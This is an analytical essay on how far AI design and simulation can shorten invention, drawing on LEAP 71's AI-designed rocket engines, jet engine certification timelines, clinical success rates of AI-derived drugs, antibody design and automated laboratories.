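On 14 June 2024, LEAP 71 fired a copper engine with 5 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust, enough to lift about 500 kg, at a test site in Westcott, England. The gas inside reaches about 3,000 °C and copper melts at about 1,080 °C, so the chamber wall has to be cooled. Kerosene cools it by flowing through channels in the wall as narrow as 0.8 mm, and then burns as fuel.

The first problem was dirt in the channels, which nobody had scanned after the printing company removed the leftover metal powder. When the engineers put the chamber in an ultrasonic bath, the liquid turned yellow and specks of metal came out. They then ran a cold-flow test, which pushes fluid through the engine without lighting it. The target was 0.67 kg per second. The first attempt reached 0.583, or 13% less, at 24 bar with the supply valve fully open. A second attempt a few minutes later reached 0.654 at only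 15 bar.

LEAP 71 (2024) attributes the unexpected resistance to the rough surface that 3D printing leaves. But the roughness can't have changed within minutes, so the first test probably also washed out some debris, as the engineers on site suspected.

Textbook formulas show why roughness matters so much in narrow channels. The pressure lost along a channel is Δp = f(L/D)(ρv²/2), where L and D are its length and diameter, ρ and v are the fluid's density and speed, and f is a friction factor. For fast flow in a rough pipe, f is about 1/[2 log₁₀(3.7D/ε)]², where ε is the height of the bumps on the wall. In a channel 0.8 mm wide, bumps of 40 micrometres instead of 20 would raise the pressure loss by about 35%. Engineers have trusted these formulas for decades, but using them requires a value for ε, which depends on the printer, the powder and the angle of each surface during printing.

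The engine then fired for 3.5 seconds with less oxygen than the design called for, which kept it cooler, and for 12 seconds with the intended mixture. LEAP 71 reports that temperatures leveled off and that an inspection found no damage. The cooling worked better than the company had expected, keeping readings around the chamber at about 140 °C.

Airborne Engineering, which owns the test stand, confirms the main result. Its *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024) states that the engine ran at 5 kN with a long burn but gives no measurements. A reporter from TCT Magazine also watched the tests.

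LEAP 71's claim that the engine was designed "without human intervention" is fair only as a description of how Noyron drew the shape. The University of Sheffield, which machined the printed engine, gave Lissner practical advice while she was writing the code, and it credits that advice with making the engine work first time.

### Aerospikes and methane engines

After the June tests, LEAP 71 revised Noyron's rules for cooling channels to allow for the extra resistance and updated its thermal model to reflect the better cooling. The company then tried a much harder design, an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. An aerospike can stay efficient from sea level to space, but the spike is difficult to cool because hot gas surrounds it.

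The 5 kN aerospike lit on its first attempt on 18 December 2024, as TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine* reports. It ran hotter than intended, so LEAP 71 decided against a second run and planned to cut the engine in half to study it. The thermal model had been updated with data from a conventional engine, but its predictions were evidently still not accurate enough for the new shape.

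Fraunhofer ILT, the German research institute that heat-treated the engine, confirms in *AI-engineered, additively manufactured copper aerospike engine* that the first attempt succeeded. It also describes the cooling performance as validated, which is more favourable than LEAP 71's own account.

LEAP 71 next built two methane-burning engines that produce 20 kN of thrust, one with a bell nozzle and one with an aerospike nozzle. According to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines*, both went from specification to first flame in under three weeks. The bell-nozzle engine reached its intended pressure and thrust, with a combustion efficiency above 93%. The aerospike reached its full pressure of 50 bar but completed only one burn because of problems during start-up. LEAP 71 says that all pressures and temperatures fell within the expected ranges, but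 it does not say how wide those ranges were.

These figures come from the company, and the test-stand operator has published no measurements to compare them with. Lissner also says that Noyron now produces kerosene engines that work first time. If so, the strong version of the argument for simulation holds for the first build of a small kerosene engine. But by then LEAP 71 had fired an engine about every four weeks for 18 months and used the results to update the rules. Methane needed new tests because its density changes sharply with temperature and pressure. In 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, Lin Kayser, the other founder, says that firings produce data "that can only be obtained in the real world".

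A comparable engine shows how much work can remain after a first firing. The Exploration Company (2026), a European spacecraft maker, began developing a 15 kN methane engine in 2022. In early 2026 it fired the engine 26 times in seven weeks, for 375 seconds in total. This engine has its own electric pumps and must be able to restart for a Moon landing, whereas LEAP 71's first engine drew propellant from pressurised tanks at the test site. The Exploration Company has since licensed Noyron to generate the shapes of engine components. It will put every design through its usual checks and tests, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines*.

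### The 200 kN engine

In March 2026, LEAP 71 and its customer Aspire Space (2026) announced a 200 kN aerospike, ten times as powerful as the largest that LEAP 71 had fired. A machine in Shanghai printed the metre-tall engine in one piece, on the first attempt, in 289 hours. Aspire Space scheduled the first firings for later in 2026. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks* gives a similar target, before 2027, and a goal of 2029 for a 2,000 kN engine. Neither company appears to have announced a firing by early December 2026.

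The successful print shows that a manufacturer can make the shape, but nobody yet knows whether the engine will work. Larger combustion chambers are more prone to violent pressure oscillations, which are hard to simulate. Engineers in the 1960s needed about 2,000 full-scale firings to fix this problem in the F-1, the main engine of the Saturn V Moon rocket.

### Endurance tests and certification

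One successful firing is weak evidence that an engine is reliable. If each firing succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. An engine that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row. To show with 95% confidence that an engine fails less than once in 100 firings, a company would need 299 successes in a row. Knowledge of the physics and of similar engines can reduce that number, but LEAP 71 has mostly fired different designs, so each design has only a short test record.

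Engineers also run endurance tests to look for damage that builds up slowly. A 12-second burn is long enough to test the cooling but not to show how the metal wears. CAS Space, a Chinese rocket company, ran its Kinecore-2 engine for a total of 620 seconds, including one 400-second burn, according to Global Times' *Main engine of China's reusable rocket passes long-duration firing test*. The total was 3.5 times the expected flight time.

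Engineers learn from the wear on tested parts as well as from sensor data. *The Real Deal* (Massie, 2025) describes how GE Aerospace takes a new jet engine apart after testing to see whether the condition of each part agrees with the performance data. A part may have performed perfectly during the test while starting to crack.

Passenger jet engines then need certification. US rules require a 150-hour endurance test and two tests showing that the engine can contain the damage if a blade breaks off at full speed, one for a fan or compressor blade and one for a turbine blade. Regulators already accept analysis in place of the milder blade test, provided it is based on component tests or experience in service.

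Some weaknesses appear only after certification. AviationPros' *CFM International Announces FAA and EASA Certification for LEAP-1B Durability Kit Upgrades* describes new turbine parts for an engine that has carried passengers since 2017. CFM, which has no connection with LEAP 71, expects the parts to double the time between engine removals in hot, harsh places like the Middle East and India. Regulators approved them in 2026, and CFM expects to switch production to them in early 2027. A stronger design agent might have predicted this wear, but only with good data on how dust and heat damage those parts.

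### How long a jet engine takes

CFM, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and France's Safran, launched the LEAP engine family in July 2008. CFM's announced dates for the LEAP-1A, the version for the Airbus A320neo, divide the programme into three phases.

| Phase | Dates | Length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to the first run of a complete engine | July 2008 to September 2013 | 62 months | 64% |
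| First run to certification | September 2013 to November 2015 | 27 months | 27% |
| Certification to airline service | November 2015 to August 2016 | 8 months | 9% |

If software had eliminated the first phase, the engine would still have taken almost three years, a 2.8-fold speedup. The real gain would be smaller, because CFM also tested fan blades and other components during the first phase. A better first design could also shorten the second phase by leaving fewer faults to correct. But a tenfold speedup, which Jeff Bezos wants for engineering projects, would require going from the first drawing to the first passenger in less than ten months.

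A new type of engine takes longer. CFM launched its RISE programme in 2021 to develop an open-fan engine, whose large fan blades turn outside the casing. FlightGlobal's *TAKE OFF project spools up* reports that flight tests on an Airbus A380 should take place in 2029 and that an engine of this kind could enter service around the middle of the 2030s. The flight tests would then come eight years after launch, and entry into service about 14 years after launch. The published dates do not separate design from testing, and the two have run side by side. CFM International's *Open Fan Advances Toward Flight Test Demonstration* (2026) counts about 500 test campaigns in the programme's first five years.

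Many of these tests check how parts behave together. Boom Supersonic, a US aircraft company, first ran its new engine's compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine together in November 2026, when it fired the engine's core. The set-up includes about 2,000 sensors, according to AVweb's *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*. Boom still has to test complete engines before production, and its airliner engine will need certification.

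### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

People who build things know a great deal that isn't in any drawing or paper. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this "tacit knowledge" in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed British laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. The design had appeared in scientific journals, and the people copying it were experienced physicists. Collins found that no laboratory succeeded using published descriptions alone. Every group that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one, through visits, telephone calls or shared staff, though such contact did not guarantee success.

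One missing detail was that certain electrical leads had to be short. Some scientists had built working lasers without knowing this, because they had copied the layout of a laser that worked. They could not have put the detail in a paper even if they had wanted to.

The study is good evidence against relying on published text, which is most of what an LLM learns from, but weaker evidence that an invention agent could not work out the missing details. Long leads slow a pulse of current, and a physicist can calculate by how much. An agent that simulated the whole circuit, including the leads, might have found the limit without visiting anyone. It would have had more trouble with a detail that depends on a particular machine or workshop.

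LEAP 71's first engine needed both kinds of knowledge. Some outlets were at 105 degrees, and a Sheffield engineer pointed out that 90 degrees would halve the machining time with little effect on performance. Lissner had also followed advice to make every hole 10% smaller than its final size, so someone had to machine them all. She learned at the test site that the workshop could simply have cut threads into some of them. Both facts are easy to add to Noyron now that someone has stated them. Other questions, such as how much powder remains in a 0.8 mm channel after cleaning, need an inspection or a test.

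### Could printing, factory data and robots shorten these stages?

LEAP 71's record supports the case for 3D printing. A printer can make an engine as a single piece, which then needs fewer suppliers and has fewer joints that could leak. A company can also change the design without paying for new moulds. Without printing, the methane engines could hardly have gone from specification to firing in under three weeks.

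However, printing also caused the rough channels and the leftover powder. A specialist company had to remove the powder from LEAP 71's first aerospike engine, Fraunhofer ILT had to heat-treat the metal, and a University of Sheffield team had to prepare the engine for the test. LEAP 71 used established alloys, so it avoided the separate problem of making a new material.

Factory data could help with such problems. If a company measures the roughness of thousands of printed channels, it can predict the roughness of the next one much better, and an agent can design around it. GKN Aerospace, which makes engine parts, already uses software at a Swedish plant to monitor metal printing and flag defects during the build, according to 3D Printing Industry. Data are scarcer for older processes, such as the precision casting that Bezos described. The data may also apply to only one machine or alloy,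 and a part that looks perfect when it leaves the printer can still crack years later.

Robots might save the most time in preparation. On a test day in June 2024, LEAP 71's team started work at 9:30 a.m. and finished the second firing just before 6 p.m., when noise rules required the site to stop. The two firings lasted 15.5 seconds in total. People spent most of the day cleaning parts, fitting sensors and checking hoses, and machines could eventually do much of this work. Other delays come more from limited test capacity than from physics. Engineers at the site told TCT Magazine about engines that took two months to develop and then waited up to 18 months for a test stand. With an 18-month wait, instant design and manufacture would shorten the 20-month project by only a tenth, because the rest of the time is spent waiting for a stand.

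More test stands, automated preparation and better process data could therefore speed up development a great deal, even if every physical test remained. Running the tests takes relatively little time, since 150 hours is less than a week. Tests for damage that builds up over years are harder to shorten. Engineers can use higher temperatures or extra dust to imitate years of service, but they need parts from real service to check whether this produces the right kind of damage.

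## Why drug discovery and biotechnology depend on experiments

Drug developers have no equations for the human body comparable to those engineers use for heat and flow in a rocket engine. An engine that passes its simulations may still overheat on the test stand, but engineers can usually trace the fault. Drug developers can calculate fairly well whether a molecule will fit a particular protein, but not whether fitting it will relieve the disease. To find that out, they usually have to give the drug to people and wait for the results.

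### From a target to an approved drug

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. A company chooses the target and looks for a molecule that binds to it. Chemists adjust the molecule until it is potent and stable enough to use. After safety tests in cells and animals, clinical trials begin. Phase I tests doses and side effects, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II tests for a benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and phase III checks that benefit in hundreds or thousands. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the results.

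The clinical success rates in the table cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* The times for the clinical stages are averages for 2011 to 2020, from a 2021 report by BIO, the US biotechnology trade association. Companies publish little about projects that never reach a trial, so the figures for the two laboratory stages are 2010 estimates by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly.

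| Stage | Question | Typical time | Success rate | Can computation answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Would acting on this protein change the disease? | Varies widely | Unclear until phase II | Sometimes, from human genetic data |
| Designing the molecule | Does it bind to the target, and can the body absorb it? | 4.5 years | 51% | Largely, with laboratory checks |
| Cell and animal tests | Is it safe enough to give to a person? | 1 year | 69% | In part, for known kinds of harm |
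| Phase I | What dose do people tolerate? | 2.3 years | 47% | In part |
| Phase II | Does it help patients? | 3.6 years | 28% | Rarely |
| Phase III | Does the benefit hold up in a large trial? | 3.3 years | 55% | No |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 1.3 years | 92% | No, but software can help prepare the file |

Multiplying the four clinical rates gives 6.7%, so about 15 programmes enter phase I for each one that reaches the market. The usual benchmark was 10.4% in 2014, according to Chancellor (2024), and had fallen to 7.9% three years before the latest figure. These rates count each pairing of a drug with a disease separately, and In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* reports 10,954 pairings in the latest set. A drug that works for one disease and fails for three others therefore counts as one success and three failures. *Benchmarking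 R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) instead compared the number of drugs that entered phase I with the number that won a first approval, and found an average success rate of about 14% for large companies.

The decline has causes besides worse drugs. Norstella attributes part of it to biomarkers, which are measurable signs such as the level of a protein in the blood. Biomarkers let companies drop a weak drug before an expensive trial. Companies have also moved into diseases whose biology they understand less well.

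Development has not become faster either. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that clinical development took a median of 8.9 years in 2024. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median at ten years in 2025.

### Binding to a target and helping patients

Merck's experimental Alzheimer's drug verubecestat shows how a well-designed molecule can fail. It blocks an enzyme that produces amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In trials it worked as designed, cutting amyloid levels in the fluid around the brain and spine by more than 60%. But in a trial with nearly 2,000 patients, those who took it declined as fast as those on placebo. A molecule that fit the enzyme better would not have helped, because reducing amyloid production did not slow the disease at that stage.

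The trial phases roughly separate these two problems. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that phase I mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how long it stays in the body, while phase II tests whether acting on the target helps.

Computers are much better suited to predicting the properties of molecules. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) credits AlphaFold's success at predicting protein shapes to a clear, measurable goal and decades of experimental data. Physical equations can also estimate how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. A good calculation is typically off by about 1 kcal/mol, which means a roughly fivefold error in binding strength. Chemists can tolerate that when deciding which 20 of 1,000 candidates to make.

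The evidence needed to choose a drug target often doesn't exist yet. Reis-Filho and Chang asked two teams of AI agents to revisit 20 major decisions by drug companies, using only what people knew at the time. Sometimes the agents chose better than the companies had, but in other cases they repeated the mistake because nobody had yet run the experiment that would have revealed it. Reis-Filho and Chang don't report how often each happened. The failures are more informative than the successes, because an LLM may have learned from its training data how a drug eventually fared, which would make the agents look better than they were.

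In mathematics, an agent can check thousands of answers while it searches. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with biomedical research, where each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

### Why screening grew cheaper while drugs grew dearer

Drug companies have already tried searching faster. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per approved drug rose nearly a hundredfold from 1950 to 2010, doubling about every nine years.

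The selection formula from the discussion of exploits may explain how both could happen. In that formula, the winner's expected true quality is rσm, where r is the test's predictive validity, σ is the spread in true quality, and m rises slowly with the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected quality is 1.62σ at r = 0.5 and 1.94σ at r = 0.6. With 10,000 candidates and r still at 0.5, it is 1.93σ, so raising predictive validity by 0.1 improves the expected result about as much as testing ten times as many candidates.

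By the same arithmetic, a company that switches from a test with r = 0.6 to a cheaper one with r = 0.5 must screen ten times as many compounds to get the same result. If r falls to 0.4, even screening a hundred times as many leaves it worse off, at 1.75σ.

Scannell and Bosley reached a similar result with a different model, in which each test passes or rejects candidates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 would make a successful drug, and a test passes half of the good candidates but only 1% of the bad ones. The ratio of good to bad candidates rises fiftyfold, from about 1:1,000 to 1:20. A second test with the same error rates would raise it to 2.5:1 if its errors were independent of the first test's, but would add nothing if it passed exactly the same candidates. They found that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in predictive validity can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change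 in screening capacity.

They suggest that costs have risen because diseases with good tests now have decent treatments, so researchers have moved on to diseases with worse tests. A drug that kills bacteria in a dish at a safe concentration will often kill them in a patient too, so that test helped produce many antibiotics. For diseases such as Alzheimer's, success in mice is a poor predictor of success in patients. This explanation is a hypothesis, and companies seldom know the predictive validity of their tests because almost none of the candidates that a test rejects ever reach a patient. Stricter regulation and competition from good existing drugs may also explain part of the rise.

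An AI model trained to predict the results of a laboratory test is limited by how well that test predicts benefit in patients. Suppose a cell test has a correlation of 0.5 with benefit, and the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the cell test. If the model's errors are random, its correlation with benefit is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The model can still be useful because it can score a million compounds instead of 1,000, which raises the expected benefit of the top-scoring compound from 1.62 to 2.19 standard deviations above the average. But a cell test with a correlation of 0.7 would do slightly better with only 1,000 compounds.

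### How much faster a drug could reach patients

Amdahl's law, which limited the gain from faster engine design, applies to drugs too. If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster, that share shrinks to p/s of the old total and the rest still takes 1 − p, so the overall speed-up is:

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − p).

If designing the molecule takes 4.5 years, cell and animal tests take one year, and the clinical stage takes ten years, a drug takes 15.5 years to develop. Design makes up 29% of that time. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a usual range of 10 to 15 years, slightly below this total.

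| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 years | 1 |
| Design three times faster | 12.5 years | 1.24 |
| Instant design | 11 years | 1.41 |
| Instant design and no cell or animal tests | 10 years | 1.55 |
| Design three times faster, and a five-year clinical part | 7.5 years | 2.07 |

*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical part. With that figure, instant design would speed up the whole process by a factor of 1.48 instead of 1.41. A tenfold speed-up would require going from a chosen target to an approved drug in less than 19 months.

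In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the same law to academic biology. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

The formula describes one project, however, and AI could also increase the number of projects that succeed. If better targets doubled the phase II success rate to 56% and nothing else changed, 13.3% of programmes would reach the market, and companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of phase I trials. Each drug would still take as long to develop. Time matters most to a patient waiting for a particular treatment, but for medicine as a whole, doubling the number of new drugs might be worth more than designing them instantly.

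### Success rates of AI-derived drugs

The most cited figures come from a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, who searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in phase I and four of ten in phase II. The drugs included molecules that AI had designed, old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and drugs for targets that AI had suggested.

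The phase I success rate of about 87% is well above Norstella's 47%, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 96%. The phase II result is less clear. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports an analysis that compares the 40% favourably with an industry average of 29%. But the 40% is based on only ten drugs, so the interval runs from about 17% to 69%. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 28% chance of success, would produce four or more successes about 30% of the time.

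Newer figures show the same pattern. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares programmes at small drug companies over the latest three years. Those that used AI had a phase I success rate of 75%, substantially higher than the rate for similar programmes without it, but their phase II rate was about the same. Too few had finished phase III to compare. Roland, who works for IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, cautions that the group was small and that success rates across the industry had not changed.

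AI probably helps chemists make molecules that people tolerate, but the choice of projects may explain some of the difference. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues argue that most AI programmes pursue well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. "Success" in phase I usually means the company moved the drug into phase II, which is partly a business decision. A start-up with a single promising drug may continue testing it where a large company would stop.

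A higher phase I success rate would be valuable even if the success rates of later phases stayed the same. Replacing 47% with 75% in the table raises the overall success rate from 6.7% to 10.6%. The saving is smaller than that increase suggests, since phase I trials cost much less than later ones.

### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is the most complete test so far, because AI contributed to both the target and the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico's software analysed data from patients' tissue and identified the protein TNIK as the target, and generative models then proposed molecules to block it. This work took about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

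*Redefining drug discovery* reports that the phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. The trial lasted 12 weeks and mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took the highest daily dose, 60 mg, and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo.

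This result is encouraging, especially for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines. But the trial had four groups of 17 or 18 patients, so the averages are very uncertain. The published 95% intervals run from about 11 to 186 ml for the high dose and from −116 to 76 ml for placebo, and the 119 ml difference between the two averages could still be due to chance.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in a phase III trial had received rentosertib. The trial is to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks at 47 centres in China. Its lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would be late 2029 or 2030. Rentosertib entered its first clinical trial in 2021, so the clinical stage would last eight or nine years. AI appears to have saved about three years in the laboratory, but the rest of the schedule looks ordinary.

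### Zasocitinib

Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib has much stronger clinical results. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* reports that about 30% of patients had completely clear skin in two phase III trials totaling 1,801 patients. After 16 weeks, about 70% had clear or almost clear skin, according to Takeda. A separate trial compared the drug with Sotyktu, an approved pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application and plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

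How much AI contributed to zasocitinib's design depends on what counts as AI. BioSpace describes the drug as "designed with AI" but gives no details. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with Schrödinger, whose software is best known for using physics equations to calculate how strongly molecules bind. Chemists made and tested the candidates. The drug is good evidence that simulation can help design a molecule, but weaker evidence about what a general-purpose AI system can do.

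AI also did not find the target. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. Chu notes in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* that Sotyktu was the first drug to do so. People with a genetic variant that weakens TYK2 are less likely to develop psoriasis. Takeda therefore had good reason to expect a benefit before its own trials began. Zasocitinib's large gain over Sotyktu shows that a better molecule for a known target can matter a great deal to patients.

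### AI-derived drugs that failed

In a phase II trial, BenevolentAI tested its skin cream BEN-2293 for 28 days on 91 adults with eczema. It was safe, but in April 2023 the company announced that the cream had not reduced itching or inflammation enough to meet the trial's goals, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). *AI in Drug Discovery* links the result to large job cuts at the company.

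Verge Genomics used AI to choose the target for a drug to treat the nerve disease ALS. It expected the drug to lower the blood level of a protein that damaged nerves release, but IntuitionLabs reports that the level rose. In a case like this, a superhuman chemist could at most have designed a better molecule for the wrong target.

Early signs of benefit can also disappear. In a phase II trial of REC-994, Recursion's drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, the malformations shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm the effect. Rentosertib's phase III trial could likewise fail to confirm that drug's early benefit, since the evidence for it also comes from a short, small trial.

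Some failures are weak evidence about what AI can do. DSP-1181, often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, did not continue after phase I despite a good safety record. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies often stop such drugs for commercial or strategic reasons.

### Designing antibodies

Biotechnology depends less on testing in patients when the goal is a protein with a simple, measurable property. An antibody, for example, is a protein that binds to a specific molecule, and a laboratory can test within days or weeks whether a new one does. According to Reis-Filho and Chang, researchers can check an answer in protein design nearly as quickly as in software.

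Hit rates in this field have risen quickly. In June 2025 the start-up Chai Discovery reported results for Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies from scratch. The company tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets, and about 16% of the designs bound to their targets. Older methods often required screening thousands or millions of candidates.

Chai found at least one binder for half of the targets. If every design had the same 16% chance of binding, testing 20 designs per target would give a 97% chance of finding at least one binder for each, so the model must do well on some targets and badly on others. The company reported these averages itself. A binder is also only a starting point, because a drug has to bind tightly, remain stable in storage and avoid provoking the patient's immune system.

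General-purpose LLMs can run such a project too. In the Virtual Lab, a team of LLM agents built a process for designing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Starting from four known nanobodies against the coronavirus, the agents proposed 92 new ones. In laboratory tests, two of the new ones bound better to recent variants of the virus. The agents could not have identified those two without the tests.

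An AI system's contribution can be hard to separate from the laboratory's. Suppose a research group studies an enzyme for several years and shares its unpublished findings with an LLM, which then works out what the enzyme does. The discovery would be evidence that an AI system can build on unpublished experiments, but not that it can replace them. How much the LLM added would depend on what the group already knew.

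### Can a model predict how a cell responds?

A reliable computer model of a cell would let an agent test drug targets without a laboratory. Several research groups have trained large neural networks on measurements from millions of cells, hoping the networks would learn how genes affect one another. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such models in a 2025 study in *Nature Methods*.

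The main test used leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 genes in pairs, then measured the activity of thousands of other genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the remaining pairs. The baseline added the effects of the two single genes. If switching on gene A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and switching on gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts that switching on both will raise it by 3.

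All seven models had larger errors than this additive baseline, which cannot represent any interaction between genes, such as two genes that do nothing alone but kill the cell together. A drug designer would want a cell model to find such interactions.

Researchers at the biotechnology company Shift Bioscience later argued that common error measures are misleading because they give good scores to models that predict almost no change. On measures the researchers consider better calibrated, deep-learning models beat some uninformative baselines, such as the average response. That would make the models useful for suggesting experiments, but still far from able to replace them. A leukaemia cell in a dish is also much simpler than an organ, and the data cover only a small fraction of the roughly 200 million pairs of human genes, out of 20,000 genes, that could be switched on in each type of cell.

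### Better evidence before the first trial

Human genetics offers the most promising way to choose drug targets by computation. Being born with a weak version of a gene is like taking a mild drug against that gene's protein from birth. If people with the weak version rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent or treat it. These natural experiments have already happened, and databases hold genetic and medical records for millions of people, so an agent could learn from them without waiting for new results.

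In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. That is a larger gain than AI has shown so far in phase II. But if a programme without support has a 6% chance of approval, one with support has about a 16% chance, so about five in six would still fail. Inherited variants also act over a lifetime, while a patient may start a drug after decades of damage. Genetic evidence of this kind can't show whether treatment will come too late, as it may have for the patients who took verubecestat.

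Tests on human tissue could replace some of the weaker evidence from animals. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* describes research in which only about a third of highly cited animal studies led to matching results in randomised human trials. Laboratories can now grow organoids, small clusters of human cells that behave somewhat like an organ, or keep cells alive on chips with flowing fluid. In 2022 the company Emulate reported that, in a test of 27 drugs, its liver chip had detected 87% of those known to damage patients' livers and flagged none of the safe ones.

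The maker ran that study, and it covered one kind of harm. Tests of benefit are harder to build for diseases that involve the whole body or the mind, such as chronic pain or depression. If a tissue test raised predictive validity from 0.5 to 0.7, it would help more than screening a hundred times as many compounds. An AI system could help design such a test, but someone would have to compare the test's results with patient outcomes before relying on it.

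### Shorter trials and quicker approval

Companies can test a more effective drug in a smaller trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, a simple trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A drug with d = 0.25 needs about 250 patients per group, and one with d = 0.5 needs about 63. If an invention agent doubled a drug's benefit, companies could test it on a quarter as many patients.

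Safety testing separately limits how small and short trials can be. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one person in 1,000, a company must treat about 3,000 people, roughly the number in all of Takeda's phase III studies. To detect harm that takes a year to appear, it must treat people for at least a year, however effective the drug is.

Much of the delay comes from recruitment and administration rather than biology. Applied Clinical Trials reports that enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months. Blekhman also cites ethics reviews, contracts between universities, and grant applications that take 12 to 18 months. AI software could find eligible patients and prepare documents, but hospitals and regulators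 would have to change their procedures to benefit fully.

The coronavirus vaccines show how much time such changes can save. Regulators authorised the first one in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Pfizer and BioNTech overlapped trial phases, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and tens of thousands of people volunteered. The virus was also spreading so fast that within about four months 170 participants had been infected, which was enough to judge the vaccine. Researchers testing a drug to slow Alzheimer's have to wait much longer for patients to decline.

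Faster review alone would save little. The FDA aims to finish a priority review, which zasocitinib is receiving, in six months instead of ten, a saving of about 2% of the 15.5-year timeline. Regulators can save years by accepting a biomarker in place of the outcome that matters to patients, but the biomarker may predict that outcome poorly. In 2021 the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid from the brain, which the agency expected would slow the disease. Biogen had to run another trial to confirm the benefit, but in 2024 it abandoned both the drug and the unfinished trial.

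## How far automated laboratories remove the experimental limit

Drug developers and rocket engineers both lose time because people set up most experiments by hand and can run only a few at once. In an automated laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and machines carry out most of them. It can work through the night, and an AI system can respond to a result within minutes. This speeds up invention more when the delay comes from handling samples than when it comes from waiting for a process in them to finish.

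### The closed loop

An automated laboratory repeats a cycle of five steps. The software forms a hypothesis, for instance that more salt will raise the yield of a reaction. It writes a protocol, the exact list of volumes, temperatures and times, and robots carry it out. Instruments measure the result, and the software revises its hypothesis. Researchers call this a closed loop if nobody has to make a decision between rounds.

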